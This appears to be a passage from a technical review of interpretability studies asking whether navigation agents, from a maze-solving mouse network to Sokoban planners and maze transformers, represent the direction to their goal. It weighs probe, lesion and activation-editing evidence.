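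The third guess is the closest to a bearing, although the bearing would be to the corner. Channel 121 is evidence against it as a full explanation, because an offset doesn't change when a wall moves. The experiments so far are compatible with either of the other two guesses.

### Belief or motivation

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivations". A reader objected that it might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should first change an agent's model of the cheese's location, and the channel seems to track that model.

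The team replied that a motivation has to be built from simpler parts that don't look like motivations on their own, and that changing the network's representation of where the cheese is counts as redirecting the mouse's cheese-seeking. They added that the channels are not interchangeable, since editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects behaviour only in certain parts of the maze. In their view, each channel starts a slightly different cheese-seeking computation.

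Most of the experiments fit the objection better. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese. Copying in activations from a maze where the cheese is far away makes the mouse ignore the cheese, just as it ignores cheese that is really that far away. These edits seem to change where the network represents the cheese, without changing how strongly the mouse pursues cheese at a given place. The top-right vector is a better candidate for a motivation, and the team suggested that it raises the "priority" of the corner. But it came from a maze with a newly opened path to the corner, so it could equally encode that the corner is reachable.

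The reader worried that editing beliefs won't give reliable control over an agent that makes complicated plans, because the same false belief could lead to many different actions. The team largely agreed, and said they were more interested in how training produces such circuits. Under either interpretation, channel 55 holds a location that later layers use, and the dispute doesn't affect the question of whether the network represents the direction to its goal.

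### Later networks and several targets

Recent work has trained new networks on versions of the maze task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the task with the cheese usually at the top left and walls made of randomly placed blocks, to study training methods that make the mouse pursue the cheese itself. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains convolutional agents to reach an object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes that sometimes contain a distractor.

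A more direct sequel to the cheese-channel study examines a network that has to choose among several targets. This network is smaller, with five convolutional layers, and was trained on a game called Heist. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on its way to a gem.

They found that the same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths, and that no object had its own channels. In a test maze with one object in each of four arms and no locks, the agent went to the blue key 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in a late convolutional layer sent it to the green key 94 per cent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52 per cent of the time.

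To explain this, the researchers point out that strongly negative activations cover the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit, and fade as it collects each object. Raising activations across the whole layer therefore imitates a later stage of the game, when the green key comes next. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why lowering the activations leads the agent to the red key. Their better evidence comes from setting the activations in three of the four arms to zero, which is within the normal range. The agent then went to the remaining arm every time. It still avoided the zeroed regions when they shuffled the objects, so these edits, like those to the cheese channels, steer the agent by location rather than by object.

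They also trained linear probes to predict the current target and the direction the agent should move. In the table, "conv" stands for a convolutional layer and "fc" for a fully connected one.

| What the probe predicts | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction to move | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

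The researchers think the network identifies its target first and works out its moves later. The order is similar in the cheese network, where location comes before the signals for "up" and "right". But the direction scores don't rise steadily, and conv3a already does almost as well as fc2. The probes predict the direction to move, so they measure the route or the next action and don't test for the bearing to the goal. The drop to chance at fc3 is also odd, because the researchers describe that layer as compressing information into the final action probabilities and value estimates. If it determines the agent's moves, a probe should be able to read the direction from it.

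## Goal vectors in recurrent navigation agents

Unlike the mouse's network, most recurrent agents have to remember where the goal is once it is out of view. (Sokoban agents, which see the whole board, are an exception.)

A bearing alone would be a poor thing to remember. Suppose the goal is due east and the agent moves one square north. If the goal was three squares away, the displacement changes from (3, 0) to (3, −1), and the goal now lies 18.4° south of east. If it was only one square away, the displacement changes to (1, −1), and the goal lies 45° south of east. An agent that had stored only "east" couldn't tell these cases apart. A displacement is much easier to update, because the agent only has to subtract its latest move m:

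d_new = d_old − m

A recurrent agent can therefore benefit from storing the displacement to its goal, or its own position and the goal's, and computing a bearing only when it chooses an action, if at all. Researchers have mostly found representations of location in these agents, although in several cases the designers had supplied part of the information that the researchers later decoded.

### Three agents from 2018

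Mirowski and colleagues trained agents to travel between destinations in New York, London and Paris using photographs from Google Street View. The agent sees a 60° view and can turn by 22.5° or 67.5° either way, or move forward. Its goal input describes how close the destination is to a set of fixed landmarks, and stays the same as the agent moves. The agent doesn't receive its own position, so it has to recognize places from the photographs. It would therefore have to compute an egocentric bearing to the destination, which would help it choose a turn.

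The main design contains two LSTMs. The goal LSTM receives the destination and the processed image. The policy LSTM chooses the action, and it receives 64 numbers from the goal LSTM instead of the destination itself. Mirowski and colleagues hoped that these numbers would encode directions relative to the agent. They also trained the goal LSTM to predict the agent's compass heading, which is one of the quantities needed to compute the egocentric bearing.

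The decoding error of about 60°, reported earlier, came from decoding the 256 hidden units of the goal LSTM. The decoder chose among 16 directions, so even a perfect one would have been off by 5.6° on average, far too little to explain the 60° error. Mirowski and colleagues concluded that the units contain some directional information but not an orderly spatial code. They didn't report decoding the 64-number message, although the policy LSTM could use a direction only if that message contained it.

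Their transfer experiment gives indirect evidence about what the goal LSTM sends to the policy LSTM. They trained an agent on four districts of Manhattan, with a separate goal LSTM for each, then froze the rest of the network and trained a new goal LSTM for the Wall Street area. This worked about as well as training on all five districts together. The policy LSTM had not been trained on Wall Street, so the messages it responds to must mean much the same in every district. They could encode the direction to the goal, such as "ahead on the left", or an action, such as "turn left".

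Transfer worked better when the designers removed the policy LSTM's direct access to the image. The message then had to contain all the information the policy needed about the street ahead, so it probably encoded more than a bearing and may have come close to specifying the action.

The agent seems to have learned more than a table of destinations. In another test, Mirowski and colleagues withheld a quarter of the possible destinations during training. The agent later failed to reach 11 per cent of them when they lay in squares about 250 metres across, and 38 per cent when the squares were about a kilometre across. But it covered the first half of the distance in about the same time in both cases (229 and 243 steps), so it could evidently head roughly towards an unfamiliar destination even when it couldn't find the exact place.

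*Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) describes MERLIN, an agent that isn't told where its goal is. MERLIN explores randomly generated three-dimensional rooms until it finds the goal, and the software then moves the agent to a random place. It has 90 seconds to return to the goal as often as it can. One part of the network learns to predict observations and future reward, and writes compressed records of what the agent sees to an external memory. The policy can read this memory, but training the policy doesn't change the part that makes predictions.

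Wayne and colleagues decoded the goal's allocentric position on a 15-by-15 grid, using the predictor's state and the records it retrieved. The average error, measured as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, was 1.67 units. If goals were spread evenly over the grid, always guessing the centre would give an error of about 7.5. Decoding became more accurate with repeated visits to the goal, and it was less accurate for two comparison agents trained without the predictor.

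MERLIN had thus inferred a goal location that was not in any of its inputs. An error of 1.67 units would change the bearing to the goal by at most about 10° from ten units away, if the agent's estimate of its own position were exact. But the goal's position stays the same as the agent moves, so finding it in the predictor doesn't show that the policy converts it into a direction.

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, addressed the question more directly by decoding both the distance to the goal and its allocentric direction. However, they gave the network a code for the goal's location. The network still had to combine this code with its own position to get a direction, so it may compute the direction itself. Their lesion removed the supplied code, not the decoded direction, so it tested whether the agent relied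 on that input. This is a weaker result than showing that later layers use a computed direction.

### Two ways to move in twenty small agents

Lan and colleagues looked for separate groups of units that support different ways of navigating. They trained 20 copies of the grid-world agent described earlier, each starting from different random weights. Every trial used a new 8-by-8 grid, with an arbitrary number identifying each square. Some grids were open, and others contained eight obstacles whose coordinates the agent received.

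The agents could move with a direction action ("up", "down", "left" or "right") or a state action, which chose a neighbouring square by its identity. Both kinds of action led to the same four squares. When both were available, the agents used directions for 73.2 per cent of their moves. Like people, they were more likely to choose states next to the goal, a landmark or a square they had already visited.

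Lan and colleagues treat direction actions as a sign of a vector-based strategy and state actions as a sign of a transition-based strategy, which relies on knowing which squares connect. This is plausible, but the choices alone don't show which quantities the network computed. An agent might choose "up" because it remembers that the square above leads to the goal, or choose a neighbouring landmark by comparing its coordinates with the goal's.

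They measured how well each of the 100 LSTM units predicted the scores the policy gave its actions. They called the units that best predicted the four direction scores "vector" units, and those that best predicted the four state scores "transition" units. A third group, the "unspecialized" units, predicted both kinds of score worst.

The paper gives the size of these groups as ten units in the main text and in the description of how the groups were chosen, but as 20 in a figure caption and in the description of the decoding. One statistical test covers 600 units, which matches 20 agents with three groups of ten each. Each lesion therefore probably set the activations of ten of the 100 units to zero.

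| | Vector units | Transition units |
|---|---|---|
| Best at predicting | Scores for direction actions | Scores for state actions |
| Lesion does more harm than the other groups' lesions when | Only directions are available | Only states are available |
| Lesion's effect when both are available | Fewer direction actions | Fewer state actions |
| More accurate for decoding | The locations of the agent and the goal | Whether the goal or a landmark is adjacent |

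The first two lesion results form a double dissociation, in which one lesion does more harm in one task and the other lesion does more harm in the second task. If the lesions only caused general damage, the more damaging one would be worse in both tasks. The agents therefore rely on partly separate sets of units for their two kinds of action.

The evidence that vector units encode a goal vector is weaker, because Lan and colleagues selected these units by how well they predict the scores of direction actions. A unit that encoded only "the next move is up" would also pass this test. The unspecialized units are also a weak control. They were chosen for having little relation to the actions, so removing them should do little harm. A better comparison would be to lesion units that vary as much as the vector units but predict the actions less well.

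### Why two decoded locations are not a bearing

The decoding results help somewhat, because Lan and colleagues trained those linear probes to predict the coordinates of the agent and the goal instead of actions. On held-out time steps, the errors for both locations were lower in the vector units than in the transition units.

Decoding the goal's location is the less impressive of the two, since the agent receives an estimate of it as input. The noise in each coordinate has a typical standard deviation of 0.91 squares, so the estimate is off by about 1.1 squares on average. Decoding from a group of units that only copied this input would give about the same error.

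The agent's own location is harder to determine, because the agent has to infer it whenever it isn't on a landmark. When Lan and colleagues plotted the average activations of one agent's vector units for different squares along the main directions of variation, the points formed a recognizable map of the grid, especially after the agent had encountered a landmark. Many individual vector units also responded to the same region of the grid across different maps.

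As explained earlier, the displacement is linearly readable wherever both locations are, so a displacement probe wouldn't give an independent test.

The size of the error in decoding displacement could still be informative. If the errors in the two locations are independent and about one square each, the displacement error should be about 1.4 squares. A much smaller error would mean that the units encode the goal's position relative to the agent more precisely than either location, as a dedicated displacement code might. Lan and colleagues decoded only the two locations, so this comparison has not been made.

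The agent could also act well without computing a bearing. The two 64-unit layers between the LSTM and the action scores could compare the two locations one axis at a time, which is enough in an open grid.

The results with obstacles are also inconclusive. Having only direction actions hurt people's performance more when there were obstacles, as we'd expect if they used directions to follow a straight line. The agents showed a small opposite effect. One likely reason is that the software removed blocked moves before the agent chose, so a policy that followed the bearing would automatically step sideways at an obstacle. Eight scattered obstacles also rarely force a long detour.

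A bearing probe would also be hard to interpret in this task because the goal is so close. The researchers designed the agents' task to match the human trials, which started four moves from the goal. At that range, a sideways error of 0.91 squares in the goal estimate changes the bearing by 13° to 18°. Larger grids with long walls would make the bearing easier to measure accurately and to separate from the route.

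### A ring of states in a maze agent

Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, gave their agent much less information. It receives only the three-by-three patch of squares around it, with no coordinates for itself or the goal, and can move up, right, down or left. The mazes are 10-by-10 grids with obstacles on about 30 per cent of squares. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact, so it can use what it learned on the first journey to find a shorter path on the next.

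Jin and Jia used evolution to train an agent whose recurrent state has 128 activations. In each generation, they tested 100,000 slightly altered copies of the network on 200 new mazes and moved the weights towards the more successful copies. The trained agent reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 unfamiliar mazes. Its final paths scored 0.92 for optimality, so it had clearly retained useful information about each maze.

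Jin and Jia fed the network the sequence of observations from a good path over and over, starting from various recurrent states, and kept the runs in which its actions matched the path. When they plotted the activations along their main directions of variation, the points often formed a ring. States with the same "direction" lay close together, and distance to the goal sometimes corresponded to distance from the ring's centre.

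The recording method could produce a ring. A network that receives the same observations in a loop and settles into a repeating cycle will trace a closed curve in activation space, whatever those observations mean. Position on the curve might then reflect only how far the agent is along its path. The arrangement by direction suggests that position reflects more than this progress, but Jin and Jia don't specify whether "direction" means the bearing to the goal, the latest move or the path's overall direction.

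Their main quantitative test compares activations with whole paths. They converted each path into a 21-by-21-pixel image, brightest along the path and fading with distance from it. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of activations and the weighted sum of pixels that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first ten correlations were each above 0.8.

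These correlations need to be compared with chance, because the method picks the best of many weighted sums. With 4,000 independent samples, 128 activations and 441 varying pixels, the highest correlation would be about 0.5 even if the activations were unrelated to the paths. Correlations above 0.8 still indicate a real relationship, but they are closer to chance than they may seem.

Jin and Jia also tested networks with random activations, but their descriptions of the result conflict. In the main text, they report correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2. In a figure caption, they describe a random network whose activations they constrained just enough to produce particular actions, and report that the first few correlations were strong but fell rapidly from the fourth onwards.

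If the caption is right, the actions alone can account for the strongest correlations. A code for direction needs only two dimensions, so those correlations could include all of it. The later correlations would then be better evidence that the network had learned something about the maze, such as the shape of the path, but not that it represented the direction to the goal.

### What happened when the researchers changed the ring agent's memory

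Jin and Jia next tested whether the highly correlated dimensions affect behaviour. They took the recurrent state associated with the best path through a maze and copied it into an agent facing that maze. With the copied state, the agent most often needed about 50 steps to settle on a successful route, compared with about 250 normally.

They then split the copied state into the dimensions that correlated highly with the path pictures and the rest. When they kept the highly correlated dimensions and randomized the others, the peak was still near 50 steps. When they did the reverse, it returned to about 250. The information the policy used was therefore in the highly correlated dimensions.

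The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that perturbing these dimensions doubled path length and halved success. The detailed results give figures only for the time needed to settle on a route. By that measure, randomizing the dimensions removed the advantage of the copied memory and left the agent performing about as well as it normally would, not worse.

The copied state might hold the goal's location, the sequence of turns, or the positions of important walls. Any of these would help an agent settle on a route faster, so the experiment can't show that the state encodes the direction to the goal. A more specific test would change only the angle in the ring's plane and check whether the agent turned by a matching amount.

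### Goal bearing or direction of travel

The path pictures don't establish what the ring represents either. Each picture shows the whole route, so it stays the same as the agent moves, while the bearing to the goal changes. In a maze with scattered obstacles, the route's direction will often be similar to that bearing, since a short path usually heads roughly towards the goal.

The earlier wall, with its opening at y = 4, distinguishes between the possibilities. The table shows an agent taking the shortest path from (2, 1) to the goal at (5, 1), with angles measured anticlockwise from east.

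| Agent's position | Goal bearing | Next step of the route | Latest move | Start to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0° | 90° | None yet | 0° |
| (2, 3) | −34° | 90° | 90° | 0° |
| (2, 4) | −45° | 0° | 90° | 0° |
| (4, 4) | −72° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| (5, 4) | −90° | −90° | 0° | 0° |
| (5, 2) | −90° | −90° | −90° | 0° |

If the ring's angle tracks the goal bearing, it should turn gradually from east to south. If it tracks the next step, it should jump from north to east and then to south. It should make the same jumps one step later if it tracks the latest move, and stay at east if it tracks the overall direction from start to goal. Researchers could label each recorded state with all four directions and see which label best matches the state's angle on the ring.

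A second test would be to move the opening to y = 0. If the ring tracks the next step, it should then begin at south once the agent has learned the new route. For now, direction of travel or the shape of the route seems the more likely explanation, because Jin and Jia matched the activations to travelled paths, and a network constrained only by its actions may reproduce the strongest correlations.

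### Foraging agents and the value of extra training

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports that a linear decoder couldn't reliably recover the agent's own past or future position, in egocentric coordinates, from the recurrent state. This doesn't show whether the agents represent the direction to a goal, because the decoder wasn't predicting the goal's position.

These agents forage in a 96-by-96 grid with lakes, predators and moving cows. They have no single goal, and earn reward by keeping their health, food, water and energy high. Their first trips form widening loops around the starting point, and they later return directly to places where they found food. They must remember something about those places, since food often lies outside their 9-by-11 view.

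The decoder could recover the agent's position, relative to its starting point, 50 to 100 steps in the past and future. However, these agents also learned to predict their current position as an extra task alongside earning reward. Without this task, decoding fell to chance and the agents did worse in large arenas. Reward alone was evidently not enough to produce a linearly readable position code in this setting.

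Decoding a future position is also limited evidence of a destination, because an agent that tends to keep moving in the same direction will have a predictable position for some time even without a destination. A better test could use the study's analysis of food patches, which examines the agent's choice 50 steps before it eats. A researcher could fit a probe to the bearing of the chosen patch at that moment and check whether the probe is less accurate for patches that the agent knew about but didn't choose.

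*Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023) reports a related effect in agents trained on a simulation of an animal searching for a hidden platform. Adding auxiliary tasks to their training increased the agents' direction coding. But the units resembled head-direction cells, which respond to the direction an animal is facing rather than the direction to its goal, although knowing which way it faces helps an agent compute an egocentric goal bearing.

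An agent's task and actions also affect which frame of reference it uses. *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations* compares the guidance and aiming tasks described earlier. Location codes similar to place cells appeared mainly when an agent used allocentric navigation to find a fixed, unmarked goal. Egocentric vector codes appeared when an agent used egocentric navigation to reach a visible cue. Agents could learn either task with either kind of navigation, so the task alone didn't determine the code.

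This makes the foraging result less surprising. The grid's size and orientation stay the same across arenas, and the extra task rewards a code for position relative to a fixed origin. It would be better to look for an egocentric code in an agent that has to turn towards a visible, moving goal.

### Blind agents and long walls

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* studies blind agents that receive the goal's position and their own at every step, so they don't have to remember either. Their memories instead contain information about the surroundings. The agents retain information from about 1,000 earlier steps, and the researchers could decode maps of the house from the agents' recurrent states. These maps tended to leave out exploratory detours.

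The agents tend to follow walls, which could make them especially useful for testing whether they encode their bearing to the goal. An agent walking along a wall may move away from the goal for many steps, which separates its bearing to the goal from its next action.

Editing the encoded bearing when the agent reaches the end of a wall would test whether the agent uses it. Suppose the goal lies to the left and the way is clear on both sides. If the edit moves the encoded bearing to the right, an agent that uses it should turn right when it leaves the wall. The researcher would have to repeat the edit at each step until the turn was complete, because the sensors would keep supplying the true positions. The same edit should make little difference while the agent is still following the wall, unless the encoded bearing also helps it decide when to leave.

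## Plans stored square by square in Sokoban and maze solvers

The hard part of the puzzle Sokoban is choosing the right moves in the right order, not remembering where the goals are. The agent walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It pushes a box by walking into it and can't pull one, so a single bad push can make the level impossible to finish.

### Why heading for the target fails

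Suppose a box is at (2, 1), its target is at (5, 1), and the agent stands between them at (3, 1). The target is due east of both. To push the box east, the agent must first walk around to (1, 1), on the far side of the box, so it starts by moving away from the target. If it walks into the box from where it stands, the box moves west to (1, 1). With a wall along column x = 0, the agent could then never get west of the box, so the box could never reach its target.

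Walls also restrict boxes more than they restrict the agent. In the earlier grid with a wall at x = 3, an agent can walk through an opening at y = 4. A box that goes through the same opening stays in the top row for good, because the agent can't stand above it to push it down. Openings at y = 3 and y = 2 work for boxes too. The arrows below show which way the agent has to push the box from each square to get it to the target (T).

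```
        opening at y = 3      opening at y = 2

y = 4    . . . # . . .         . . . # . . .
y = 3    . . → → → ↓ .         . . . # . . .
y = 2    . . ↑ # . ↓ .         . . → → → ↓ .
y = 1    . . ↑ # . T .         . . ↑ # . T .
y = 0    . . . # . . .         . . . # . . .
```

In both versions, the target is due east of the box's starting square, but the arrow at (2, 2) points up in one and right in the other. Each arrow gives the direction of the box's route at one square it will cross.

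### An agent that computes several times per move

The Sokoban agents in this section all use the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose activations form grids and whose weights are convolutions. The DRC agents have three such layers with 32 channels each. Every channel is a grid that matches the board, so each square has its own set of activations.

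Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times. Each pass is called a "tick". The last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so the network has nine layers of computation per move. The convolutions pass information only to neighbouring squares, but a pooling step also sends a summary of each channel to the whole board.

During training, the agent receives rewards for placing boxes and finishing the level, and a small penalty for each step. It has no separate module for predicting the results of moves, so any ability to plan has to develop during training.

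### Probes for what will happen on each square

Bush and colleagues labeled every square with the side from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label can be "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never". They could assign the labels only after an episode had ended, because the labels depend on what the agent goes on to do.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which is computed for each of the five labels, penalizing both false alarms and misses, and then averaged. At all three layers, their linear probes scored far higher than probes on the raw observation. Probes on the second layer usually scored slightly higher than those on the first, but the differences between layers were small. Bush and colleagues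 suspect that the network refines one plan from layer to layer.

The gap between these probes and the baseline is good evidence that the network computes the plan. An observation shows the boxes, walls and targets, but not which way each box will go. To store "up" at (2, 2) in the example, the network has to combine information about the box, the target and the opening.

### How the arrows appear

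Bush and colleagues also drew the decoded box directions as arrows on the board at successive ticks. Arrows appeared beside boxes and targets and extended from both ends until they met, often for several boxes at once. In one level, the arrows first marked a route down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, they showed a longer route instead. When the researchers added a wall across a stored route, the arrows changed to a different route. Removing a wall to open a shortcut changed the arrows in some levels but not in others.

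These are chosen examples, mostly from handcrafted levels, so they don't show how often the network corrects a bad route. A larger test held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The decoded arrows predicted the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks passed.

Another test placed a box next to the entrance of a corridor, with one target at the entrance and a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearest target blocked the corridor and lost the level. With a corridor of length 2, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. To solve that many, it needed two extra steps at length 10 and three at length 14. This result fits a computation that advances along the corridor, because a bearing to the far target would take no longer to compute in a long corridor than in a short one.

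### Forcing the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent uses the stored directions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent took when they didn't intervene. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the first square of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

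| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits often worked too, probably because the levels offered only two routes and disrupting one left the other. Their success varied widely between random vectors, but the probe vectors did better on average in every comparison. The researchers marked only the first direction of the long route, and in the examples they plotted, the network filled in the rest. Merely overwriting the next action wouldn't explain this change in the stored plan.

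### Smaller edits on harder levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and tested it on especially hard levels. They left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan was still forming. Their linear probes had an F1 score of 86.4 per cent for box directions and 72.3 per cent for agent directions. The box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy.

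Their editing method changes the activations as little as possible. Let p be the probe's weights for a direction, so that h · p is that direction's score at a square. To raise the score to a chosen value α, they replaced h with

h + p · max(0, α − h · p)/‖p‖²

This edit changes nothing if the score is already at least α, whereas Bush and colleagues' edit adds p whatever the score is. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other directions to zero.

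On average, editing a box direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases, compared with 7.1 per cent for agent directions. Edits to a box direction tended to fail when the new push would have trapped the box against a wall. The researchers therefore also calculated a "best case", which tries all three alternative directions and counts a success if any works without trapping the box. The best-case rate was 82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the agent. The extra attempts alone could account for the increase for boxes, because three independent attempts with a 49.3 per cent chance each would produce at least one success 87 per cent of the time.

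The agent scores are far below those of Bush and colleagues, but the experiments differ. Bush and colleagues marked several squares in levels designed to have a second route, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, in hard levels where the alternative might make no sense. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the activations at other squares still conflicted with the edit. When they stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan, as one would expect if the plan is spread over the whole route.

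The agent also seems to take extra steps to allow more of this computation. It often walks in circles before pushing a box, and the decoded plan changes 60 per cent faster while it circles than at other times.

### Channels that hold the route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that they could read much of the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of the DRC agent and found 20 that each represent pushing a box in one direction. If a "right" channel has a high value at a square, the agent will push a box right from there. Another ten channels do the same for the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 channels path channels.

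Some path channels are short-term, covering roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later steps. The network can therefore store two directions for the same square when two boxes will cross it at different times. Once the first box has passed, the later direction moves into a short-term channel.

The network stores the agent's next action in separate channels from its planned route. Four channels mark the next move at the agent's own square, and another four spread that move over the whole board for the output layers to use. Researchers can therefore tell the stored route apart from the next action, which they can't do in the cheese-seeking mouse's network.

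Taufeeque and colleagues tested the path channels by erasing the values carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute them from the current observation. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, so the plan evidently accumulates over several steps. The reduction was 10.5 per cent when they erased the other 37 channels in the same way, and 41.3 per cent when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels.

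They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with the best-case scores for the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
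| Agent directions, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The highest scores are unsurprisingly near-perfect, since those channels feed almost directly into the output. The agent path channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test included many moments when it was. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to their weight on channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect it.

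### How a plan grows and stops

To work out how a plan grows, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the kernels, or convolution weights, that connect the path channels. An idealized version of the process would solve the example with the opening at y = 3 as follows.

1. The network activates directions beside the box and the target, such as "up" at (2, 1) and "down" at (5, 2).
2. Pushing a box up from (2, 1) takes it to (2, 2), so a forward kernel activates "up" there too.
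3. A backward kernel extends the other end of the plan. A box pushed down to (5, 2) must have come from (5, 3), so "down" becomes active at (5, 3).
4. A turning kernel passes activation from one direction to another. "Up" at (2, 2) activates "right" at (2, 3), and "right" then spreads through the opening to (4, 3).
5. A push right from (4, 3) leads to (5, 3), where "down" is already active, so the two ends now connect.

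The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a chain of arrows usually turns only where it can't continue. On their own, the kernels would extend the plan into walls and beyond targets, but other parts of the network prevent this by adding negative values to the path channels at those squares.

Negative values spread through the same kernels, which lets the network undo a plan that leads to a dead end. In one 20-by-20 level, a chain growing back from the target ran into a wall. The negative value there spread back along the chain and weakened it until another branch took over and reached the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive instead, the stored plan went through the wall. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when an arrow beside a negative value had faded. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term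 channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones.

The short-term directions at a square also suppress one another. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active. In 2024 they had found no sign that the agent held several plans at once, and had concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search by comparing plans. In this level, however, it did hold competing routes, at least briefly.

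However, the network doesn't seem to compare the lengths of those routes. In another level, the researchers started it with two partly built routes, of 13 and 7 moves, that each needed two more squares to reach the target. It chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer needed three more squares and the shorter still needed two. The network normally picks short routes because they connect sooner. This differs from spreading distances out from the goal, which would store the number of remaining moves in each square.

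The chains also fade as they get longer. The original network solved zig-zag levels only up to 15 by 15. Multiplying the weights that update its recurrent state by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 by 25, which is good evidence that the kernels build the route.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and kernels in four more networks they trained separately. They can't yet explain what determines when the agent switches between boxes, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan.

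### Connections between squares in maze transformers

Maze-solving transformers provide evidence about how networks represent which squares connect, an earlier stage of route finding. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each text lists the pairs of connected squares in random order, then gives the start and the target. The network then writes the path one square at a time.

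The researchers took the activations at a single symbol, the marker that opens the path, and trained a linear probe for each of the four sides of every square. Together, the probes could reconstruct most of the walls in a maze. They worked best at layer 2 of the most successful network, which has 12 layers. (Probes for the outer edges get some help from the fact that the outer walls are always there.)

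Some networks solved mazes well without a readable map. In a smaller network, the researchers found an attention head that mostly reads from squares that can be reached from the current position in one move without crossing a wall. They didn't test whether changing the map would change the path.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) did make that test in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, using two six-layer networks nicknamed Stan and Terry. In both networks, first-layer attention heads combine information about the two squares in each listed pair at the separator that follows the pair. The input already contains this information, so combining it takes much less inference than forming a Sokoban plan.

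Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual connections. The network Terry has one feature for each connection, while the network Stan has two, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections. They suggest that earlier edits based on linear probes failed in networks like Stan because editing along a probe's single direction would also disturb the shared feature.

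They then switched connections on or off in the activations without changing the text. In one example, they activated the feature for a connection that the maze didn't have, and Terry's path went through it. The start and target had not moved, so the direction between them could not explain the change. For Stan, adding a connection worked in 35 per cent of cases.

Removing connections was less effective. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks depend more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Another possible reason is that later layers could reread the removed connection from the text. The removal test was uninformative for Stan because the inputs listed more connections than it could handle even without an edit.

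### A direction for each square

The Sokoban agents have linear direction features. A weighted sum of 32 activations can recover the direction a box will be pushed at a given square, and sometimes one activation is enough. But each feature describes what will happen at one square, so the network can represent "up", "right" and "down" at the same time for different parts of a route. These features therefore differ from a bearing to the goal, which would be a single direction for the whole scene at any moment.

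The features also depend on the walls, as the rerouting in Bush and colleagues' levels shows. When Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, so the arrows in those routes could not represent the direction from agent to goal.

The evidence from maze transformers is less direct, because a connection between two squares doesn't indicate which way to travel. The connection features form a map that the network could use to work out a route. Spies and colleagues showed that the path depends on this map, but not how the network uses it to choose each step.

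### Whether a bearing also exists

None of these studies reports a probe for the straight-line bearing from the agent or a box to a target. The closest test was a probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 to predict which target the agent would fill next, rather than the direction to it. The probe had an F1 score of 54.3 per cent, and editing its prediction changed behaviour as intended in only 4.6 per cent of cases.

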